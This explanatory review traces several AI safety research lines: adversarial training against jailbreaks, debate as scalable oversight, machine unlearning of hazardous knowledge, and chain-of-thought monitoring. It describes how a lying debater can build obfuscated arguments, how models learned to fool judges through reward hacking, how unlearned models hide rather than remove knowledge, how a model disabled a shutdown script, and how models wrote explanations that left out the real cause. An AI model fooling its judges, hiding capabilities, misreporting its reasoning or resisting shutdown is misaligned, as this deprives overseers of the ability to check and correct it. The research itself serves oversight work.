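Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper, was harsher on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt released in January 2026. He said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and that Redwood should have started with a project that took a month. He blamed the overstatement on pressure to look strong while competing with Anthropic for staff. Redwood's basic design, a filter that people repeatedly attack and researchers retrain, resembles the "constitutional classifiers" that Anthropic later built to block dangerous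 uses of its models. But one of the researchers who worked on them told Shlegeris that Redwood's paper had had little influence.

### Adversarial training since 2022

Later research partly supports the team's complaint about its small model. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) trained and attacked models of various sizes on several classification tasks. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, though their training used compute less efficiently. At every size studied, doubling both sides' compute favored the attackers. Extrapolating the trend to much larger models suggested that defenders might eventually have the advantage.

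Adversarial training has since made language models harder to jailbreak. *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, from October 2026, cites several such improvements but notes that safety-trained models remain vulnerable. The number of possible prompts is enormous, and a model writes its answer one token at a time, so it may learn a stock refusal without learning to correct itself once it has begun an unsafe answer. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), one public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The review also finds that deliberate searches for failures before release regularly miss some, and recommends stronger attacks and larger-scale adversarial training.

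The average-case problem hasn't gone away either. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that usually refuses a request can occasionally comply with the same wording. If it complies once in 1,000 attempts, 1,000 independent samples have a 37% chance of missing the failure. It also warns that when finding varied failures takes a lot of resources, developers cannot repeat the cycle of attack and retraining often enough. Too few repetitions was one of Redwood's regrets. Researchers are still looking for more efficient ways to measure such low probabilities, the subject of *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

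Some failures may be impossible to produce in advance, however good the search. Redwood gave the example of a model that misbehaves only when it sees a valid Bitcoin transaction record long enough to show that the year is 2030. Nobody can forge that record today, so it can't be in the training data. The team hoped for a "relaxed" form of adversarial training, in which the searcher could describe a dangerous situation without constructing it. Redwood worked on the theory for a while, but Greenblatt recalled in the podcast that it "didn't go anywhere".

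## Debate between AI systems: downgraded, then partly restored

Redwood's project depended on people being able to recognise descriptions of injuries. Some work that AI systems now produce is too long or too technical for anyone to check unaided, and rewarding whatever looks right would teach a model to make convincing mistakes. Debate is one of the main proposals for solving this problem, which researchers call scalable oversight.

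### The proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game:

1. Two systems, Alice and Bob, receive the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

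A model can learn to debate by playing against a copy of itself. After training, users need only the opening answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make honesty the best strategy. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a user asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments for either place, but if both sides always choose their strongest point, this one exchange is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, a Go beginner who can't evaluate a professional's move can still watch the game to the end and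 count the score.

### The argument from complexity theory

To estimate how far this could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program H. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The more the AI systems contribute, the harder the questions H can settle:

| Set-up | The answer is "yes" if | Complexity class |
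|---|---|---|
| H answers alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice offers a solution x | some x gives H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Bob replies with y | some x gives H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows with the question | the same pattern continues, turn after turn | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a debate, suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 95 below 500 and 75 above. The first number is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that range too. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Each extra round doubles the range they can cover, so 100 rounds would be enough for a range that no computer could search.

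The argument assumes that the judge applies H without error and that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Bob must always know which half contains the lie. Irving and colleagues called the argument an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also worried that people might believe whatever fits their existing opinions.

The only full experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw just six pixels of each image, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. But random pixels are a weak baseline, since any player who picks informative pixels helps the judge.

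### Obfuscated arguments

A team at OpenAI then tried the game with people as debaters and judges, on physics problems that the judges could not solve alone. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes how dishonest debaters dodged questions, or used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The team found remedies for these tricks, such as letting a debater question an opponent's teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate, which exposed changes of meaning.

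"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know contain an error neither can find. Suppose a liar defends a false conclusion with an argument that needs all 100 of its steps to be right. One step is wrong, but neither debater knows which, and the judge has time to check only one step. The honest debater can only pick a step at random, so in 99 debates out of 100 the judge checks a correct step and the liar wins.

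Now suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with 100 correct steps, and a dishonest opponent insists that one of them must be wrong. The judge finds a correct step every time. A judge who at first considered the two cases equally likely should then put the chance that the argument is sound at

1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.3%

If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random will miss the error 99% of the time. The chance of missing it in n independent debates is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% only after 299 debates. Checking all 100 steps would be quicker. The judge could reject every argument of this kind, but that would also penalize honest debaters with complicated arguments. Random checks work much better when a false conclusion needs many errors. If 30 of the 100 steps were wrong, nine checks would find at least one error 96% of the time.

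Barnes and Christiano described how a liar can build such arguments. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true. The liar then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, defends each of these points in the same way, and so on. The liar ends up with many plausible claims and does not know which are false.

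Cryptography has a cleaner example. Let x be the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that x is not prime. Alice still claims that it is, divides the numbers below x into ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The game looks like the one about counting primes, but Bob can't tell which range to challenge, because he would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible.

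Irving and others had pointed out years before that perfect play might require too much computation. Barnes and Christiano now observed that people could often construct such situations in ordinary language, and that the result was hard to tell from honest argument. They had hoped that debate could check arguments far too long to write out, but now called this hope "overly optimistic". In complexity theory terms, they thought debate between realistic systems could reach only the class MA instead of PSPACE. Being limited to MA means roughly that one side must be able to write out the whole proof and the judge must be able to check it.

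Their evidence was a set of worked examples, not a measured failure rate. When a commenter asked whether other physicists could find the errors, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. But nothing in the explanation of why debate fails is specific to physics.

### Experiments with a hidden text

Most later experiments tested something easier. Irving and colleagues had suggested imitating a gap in ability by giving the debaters information that the judge can't see. Reading comprehension suits this well, because the debaters read a long text and the judge sees only what they say about it.

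The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. Later that year, their *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

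Longer and more interactive debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hired debaters, some from a university debating team, to argue about a text hidden from the judge. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates. More skilled debaters made debate more accurate and consultancy less so, which is the pattern one would want as AI systems improve. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found gains with language models as debaters, and larger gains when they optimised the debaters to be persuasive.

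Experiments in which only the debaters can read the text may overstate how well debate works on other tasks. A debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise see. The judge doesn't need to follow difficult reasoning, and both debaters can usually find the relevant passage, so obfuscated arguments are unlikely to arise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments.

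Consultancy is also a weak baseline, since a judge who trusts every consultant will be right only half the time. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore also compared debate with a judge model answering alone. They added mathematics, coding, logic and image tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and did not consistently beat the judge's own answers.

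### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues looked for the conditions under which debate helps on such tasks. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it said whether the solution was right and why, and a weaker model judged. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Compared with a consultancy in which the model defended its own answer, the scores changed by these amounts:

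| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could be due to chance. In both of those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic who knows no more than the judge would be of little help.

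Rebuttals made no measurable difference. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, so these results are evidence that criticism helps, but they provide little evidence about the long exchanges that the complexity argument depends on.

Two recent experiments with human judges favour debate over consultancy. Rahman and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19. Their final judgements correlated with the truth at 0.41 after a debate and 0.20 after a consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), tested 507 people on little-known technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing both debaters. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. Accuracy rose from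 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and went from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

The improvement with debate is less impressive given that guessing would have scored 50%. The debate group started below that level, so some of its gain may have come from mistaken people becoming unsure. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

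### Training a model with debate

All these studies tested debate as a way to help a judge, but its inventors proposed it as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the strongest evidence so far that debate can work for training. The team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, the model being trained also wrote a critique of the solution for the judge to read. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25.

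Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, a failure known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept its gains. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

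(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The stability matters more than the two points, because developers without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on keeping critiques short. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge. A similar study by Wells and colleagues, published the same year, found that accuracy rose but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections.

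When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, an extra round of debate made up for it. This is some evidence that longer exchanges help during training, even though Elasky's team found no benefit from rebuttals in finished models. Neither study tested whether debate can handle obfuscated arguments, because neither had debaters break an argument into smaller and smaller parts.

### Prover-estimator debate

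In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation (*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*). But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this would mean documenting every part of the code.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates that follow only one branch of an argument, but changed what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the error, only to estimate how likely each part is to be wrong:

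1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

In the last round, Alice's reward is

s × (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the human finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In earlier rounds, the protocol scores Bob in a similar way on whether his new probabilities are consistent with his previous ones.

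In the example with 100 steps, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the one. Every step then has a 99% chance of being right, but the conclusion is certainly false. If Alice picks a step and says "too low", she gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 0.99 when it is wrong. On average she earns

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

She would do no better by saying "too high", because she can't locate the error either and so can't exploit Bob's ignorance. The main theorem shows that, for obfuscated arguments in general, Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true ones, and he doesn't need much more computation than she does.

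Whether Bob needs "not much more" computation depends on q, the number of subclaims in each round, because the bound on his computation grows with 2³ᑫ. This factor is already about a billion with ten subclaims and is too large to be useful with 100, so Alice would have to divide a long argument in stages. The theorem also proves only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the correct answers, so nobody can use it to train him.

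In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the estimator and the prover and saw no clear learning. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed near zero or below. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. But their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and often wrote subclaims unrelated to the claim above them, so the experiment is weak evidence about stronger models. Guan and Hou do not regard their result as a refutation, and they did not test obfuscated arguments.

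### Whether the stability condition holds

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all 100 steps are right and he insists that one is wrong, she can say "too low" every time, but she earns only 0.01 per debate. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

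for some small number ρ. The value of ρ depends on how many errors it takes to overturn the conclusion:

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A chain of 100 necessary steps | one wrong step | 100 |
| A majority of 50 out of 99 studies | one wrong study among the 50 | 50 |
| A majority of two thirds of the studies | errors in a quarter of the supporting studies | 4 |

With d rounds, training needs roughly ρᵈ debates to detect a lie. For three rounds, that is 64 debates if ρ is 4 and a million if ρ is 100. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects Alice's answer even when she is right. A lie still earns her nothing, so requiring a stable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

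Many scientific and legal conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence and would survive the loss of one or two. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary for alignment researchers, reports a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence. It leaves open how often such evidence can be found in practice, whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent, and whether stable arguments also exist under weaker conditions. Mathematical proofs usually fail the independence condition because one wrong step ruins them, although computer proof checkers could handle the mathematical parts of an argument.

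Barnes admired the theory but replied under their post that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the problem as telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol that rejects both does not solve it. She and Christiano had already written in 2020 that judges could trust an argument if it was robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong. But she thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had relied more on independent evidence. Irving agreed with her assessment and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

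Another commenter asked what would happen if people were consistently biased, for example towards claims that sound positive. Irving acknowledged that this could break the method, because the protocol treats human judgement in the last round as correct.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, which makes her lose, or picks a subclaim at random with suitable probabilities. If Alice is lying, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance in each round of continuing to track the lie. Unlike the earlier protocol, this one makes honesty the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average.

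Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only collect human judgements and has no information about how people reach them. The 2020 objection therefore still applies to arguments that depend on every step, and refining protocols of this kind will not remove it.

### The four dates and the partial recovery

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | May 2018 | Irving and colleagues proposed debate |
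| First public objection | 2018 or soon after | Irving and others warned that perfect play might need too much computation |
| Decisive test | December 2020 | Barnes and Christiano reported obfuscated arguments in debates between people |
| Change in what researchers do | December 2020 | They recommended theory and machine-learning experiments over further human debates, and considered other ways to trust what models learn |
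| Partial recovery | June 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues published prover-estimator debate |

The recovery could be dated later than June 2025, because the preprint from that month defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and they are listed as authors on the July 2026 revision. Anyone who gives more weight to experiments than to proofs would date the recovery to August 2026, when Kenton and colleagues showed that debate could keep a model from fooling its judge.

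Researchers had begun to invest in debate again before either of those dates. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced plans to dramatically expand research on it. But the institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among debate's requirements, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies.

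## Machine unlearning: removed knowledge or hidden knowledge

Machine unlearning aims to remove some of a model's capabilities, whereas debate and adversarial training aim to make a capable model behave well. After training, developers adjust the model's weights to remove knowledge of how to build a biological weapon, for example, while keeping the rest of its knowledge of biology. If the dangerous knowledge is gone, a jailbreak that gets around the model's refusals still can't extract it.

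Researchers first developed unlearning to protect privacy by erasing particular records or facts from a model. Erasing a whole field of knowledge is harder, because nobody can list every sentence the model learned it from.

### The benchmark and method of March 2024

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test has 3,668 four-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. Because publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related knowledge, or components of it. To check this proxy, the researchers used 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Both before and after unlearning, models scored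 about the same on these as on the public questions.

The first version of the paper called the method CUT. A later version introduced the better-known RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. Both change a model's activations on hazardous text and preserve them on harmless text. CUT works as follows:

1. Give the original model the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by a topic such as bioterrorism. Subtract the expert activations from the novice ones to get a direction h.
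2. On hazardous text, push the activations of the model in training, new(x), away from those of the original model, old(x), and towards the novice:

   forget loss = ‖new(x) − (old(x) + c·h)‖²

3. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, keep the activations where they were:

   retain loss = ‖new(x) − old(x)‖²

4. Adjust the weights of three neighbouring layers to minimise forget loss + α · retain loss.

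The constant c sets how far the activations should move, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts. The researchers applied CUT to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general abilities. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
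| Zephyr-7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SCRUB, an older method | 45.2 | 38.4 | 53.7 |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

Random guessing scores 25%. If a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, Zephyr could answer about 54% of the biology questions without guessing before CUT and 6% afterwards. For cybersecurity, the share was only about 24% before CUT.

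CUT also removed too much knowledge, including some that doctors and cybersecurity defenders need. Accuracy held up in college biology and computer science but fell sharply in introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues knew that a model might retain knowledge without showing it, so they ran two further checks. They trained linear probes on the activations of the unlearned models, which did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. It succeeded on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500. They concluded from the probes that CUT "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". In the abstract they were more careful, writing that unlearning "may be a concrete path" to reducing misuse. The Center for AI Safety's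 announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, stated without qualification that the method "removes hazardous knowledge".

### What a low score leaves open

A model can fail a test because it doesn't know the answers or because something keeps it from giving them, and the score is the same either way. *K-Bench* (2026), a later unlearning benchmark, points out that methods that change a model's weights generally assume its answers to questions are enough to show what it still knows.

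The CUT loss also doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed or hidden. The forget loss reaches zero once the activations have moved to their targets. Training could achieve this by erasing the model's knowledge or by adding a step that disrupts its calculations whenever the text is about hacking, and the loss doesn't favour erasure.

The same problem weakens the probe result, because a probe reads activations and CUT trains the model to change its activations. The knowledge could still be in the weights even if the probe can't read it from the activations. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes on RMU models get low accuracy although jailbreaks still work on those models.

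They give an exact definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and developers then make it unlearn the date. If the true date had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer if and only if

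I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger looked for an experiment that would approximate it.

### Retraining on some of the deleted facts

Earlier researchers retrained unlearned models on the deleted facts and measured how quickly the models recovered them. But retraining also teaches the facts again, so it is hard to say how fast recovery must be to show that the knowledge was never removed.

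Deeb and Roger avoided this by choosing facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. The test has three steps:

1. Apply the unlearning method to all the facts.
2. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and retrain the model on T only.
3. Test the model on V.

If the method removed the facts, training on T can't bring V back. If it only trained the model not to state facts of this kind, training on T may undo that for V as well.

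They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open model, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three of the datasets contained things the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, and WMDP questions from which they had removed overlapping items. They compared RMU with two simpler methods, one that trains the model to predict the facts badly and one that trains it on wrong answers. Each was only as strong as it could be without lowering accuracy on other material by more than 5%. They reported

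recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

Retraining the original model as well controls for any improvement that comes from practice with the question format. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three datasets.

The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing counts towards the score. Suppose the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 62% after retraining. The recovery rate is then 62/70, or about 89%. But guessing alone would score 25%, so the model has recovered 37 of the 45 points above that level, or 82%. A model that had forgotten everything would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 36%. Even with this correction, unlearning had hidden most of the knowledge rather than removed it.

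Deeb and Roger also ran RMU at strengths that ruined the model, cutting its accuracy on other material to as low as 25%, and could still recover most of the deleted years. This tested whether the methods had failed only because they had to preserve the model's other knowledge.

The results differed on a fourth dataset, which paired invented people with random birthdays and which the researchers had taught the model just before unlearning. Recovery was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, roughly what guessing would give if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. The researchers suspect that recently added facts are less deeply embedded in the model and easier to remove. Many unlearning tests use invented facts because their ground truth is clear, so these tests may make methods look more robust than they are.

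To check the test, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew contained hidden knowledge. They trained the first half of its layers on birthdays, then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, then returned to 83% after retraining. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

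The test cannot prove that knowledge is gone, because a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network might pass. It also needs independent facts, so it can't be used on a skill such as programming, where learning one part helps with the next. This limits its use for dangerous abilities, many of which are skills.

Other researchers have also recovered supposedly deleted knowledge. Nathaniel Li, the first author of the WMDP paper, did so in August 2024, and *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Microsoft Research, 2026) reports that a team at Microsoft did too.

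### Evidence from inside the models

Deeb and Roger showed that the knowledge was still present without examining the models' internals. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), by Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic, examined how the knowledge is hidden. They studied public models to which various methods had been applied to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

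They first changed the scoring by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer, instead of having it choose a letter from A to D as usual. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Some of the models scored close to 25% in the usual format.

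A right answer can also rank first because it sounds more plausible than the others, and this is probably true of many questions that a model once got right. Testing a model that had never seen the material would show how much of the effect this explains. Without that test, the ranking is only suggestive, but the comparison of neurons before and after unlearning adds a different kind of evidence.

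That comparison pointed to two kinds of concealment. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts like the trigger in a sleeper agent, setting off activity that disrupts the rest of the calculation. In others, the calculation seems to proceed normally and the right answer emerges in the middle layers, but later layers suppress it. In several models, reversing a small part of the internal change restored some of the right answers to first place, which is causal evidence that the models had retained them.

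The trigger-like mechanism was typical of the methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test, so choosing methods by their test scores may have favoured more thorough concealment. The other nine models are not necessarily successes, because a calculation that is disrupted enough would also spoil the ranking of answers.

### Leaving the material out of training

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, developers can try to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had little hidden knowledge of the subject, so anyone seeking that knowledge from them had to teach it to them first. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times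 better than existing safeguards added after training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Li and colleagues had argued in 2024 that attackers could use further training to restore knowledge filtered out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that this is possible but takes much more training than undoing unlearning. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other defences. Filtering also does nothing for a model that already exists, and Deeb and Roger had considered it impractical to filter the data and repeat the whole training.

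*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also favours intervening in the training data. It argues that models aren't organised in a way that suits removing knowledge precisely, and that a few steps of hostile training defeat current unlearning methods. Anthropic has tested a compromise called GRAM, which gathers sensitive knowledge during training into separate modules that developers can later delete. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the material out of the training data, and left the knowledge about as hard to recover. But Anthropic has not tried GRAM on its largest models, and it measured how well the models predict text rather than how well they perform real tasks. It also warns that some knowledge may be too entangled with ordinary science for either filtering or GRAM to separate. CUT's damage to virology may be an early sign of this.

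Hidden knowledge can still be safer than freely available knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach, although they think developers tend to overestimate how hard they have made it. Retraining a model or changing its neurons requires access to its weights, which customers who only exchange messages with it don't have. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for models offered in this way, as one of several safeguards. They suggested that companies give most users the unlearned model and reserve the original for approved people such as virologists and security professionals. The 2024 and 2026 results don't undermine that use, provided nobody treats a low test score as proof that the knowledge is gone.

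### The four dates

| Event | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First hopeful publication | March 2024 | Li and colleagues published WMDP and CUT |
| First public objection | August 2024 | Nathaniel Li and other colleagues reported that RMU models still gave up hazardous knowledge |
| Decisive test | October 2024 | Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of accuracy by retraining on other facts |
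| Change in what researchers do | August 2025 | O'Brien and colleagues presented filtered training data as a sturdier safeguard |

If the second date covered unlearning in general, it would be February 2024, before WMDP existed, because Lynch and colleagues had by then recovered knowledge about Harry Potter from a model that was supposed to have forgotten it. The fourth date is the least precise, because it marks the arrival of a strong alternative, and no prominent team announced that it was giving up on unlearning. Work on better methods continues. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that knowledge comes back partly because earlier methods ignored the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers before the rest of the network processes them.

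## Reading a model's written reasoning: a verdict that changed with the models

Many models now work through a problem in ordinary language before they answer. A person or a second model can check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. This doesn't require retraining the model or examining its neurons, as researchers had to do to find out what unlearned models still knew. Google DeepMind's researchers read Gemini's chain of thought to explain why it had disabled a shutdown script. Opinions of the method have changed more than once, most recently because the models changed.

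### Why the text seemed informative

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve many more hard problems if the prompt includes examples worked out step by step. Other researchers soon found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt could be enough. Wei and colleagues also suggested that people could use the steps to see how a model might have reached its answer and where it had gone wrong.

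There is a good reason to expect this. A language model writes one token at a time and passes its activations through a fixed number of layers for each, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before writing something. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text becomes part of the calculation. To multiply 47 by 86, for example, it can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042.

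But a model that can multiply 47 by 86 without writing anything could produce the same two lines, and a reader couldn't tell whether it had needed them. In that case the text is only a description, and it might not match what happened inside the model.

### Explanations that left out the cause

Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested such descriptions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (May 2023) by giving models a reason to choose a wrong answer. In one version, the right answer to every sample question in the prompt was option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 points, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern or the suggestion. Someone who read only the explanation would have concluded that the model had misunderstood the question. *Can We Trust AI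 Explanations?* (2026) calls the study the foundational demonstration of the problem in modern language models.

Later in 2023, Lanham and colleagues checked whether a model's answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. If the answer stayed the same, they argued, the model had probably reached it before writing any reasoning, so there was little reason to trust what it wrote. By this measure, faithfulness rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. That was worrying because it suggested that better models would write less faithful reasoning.

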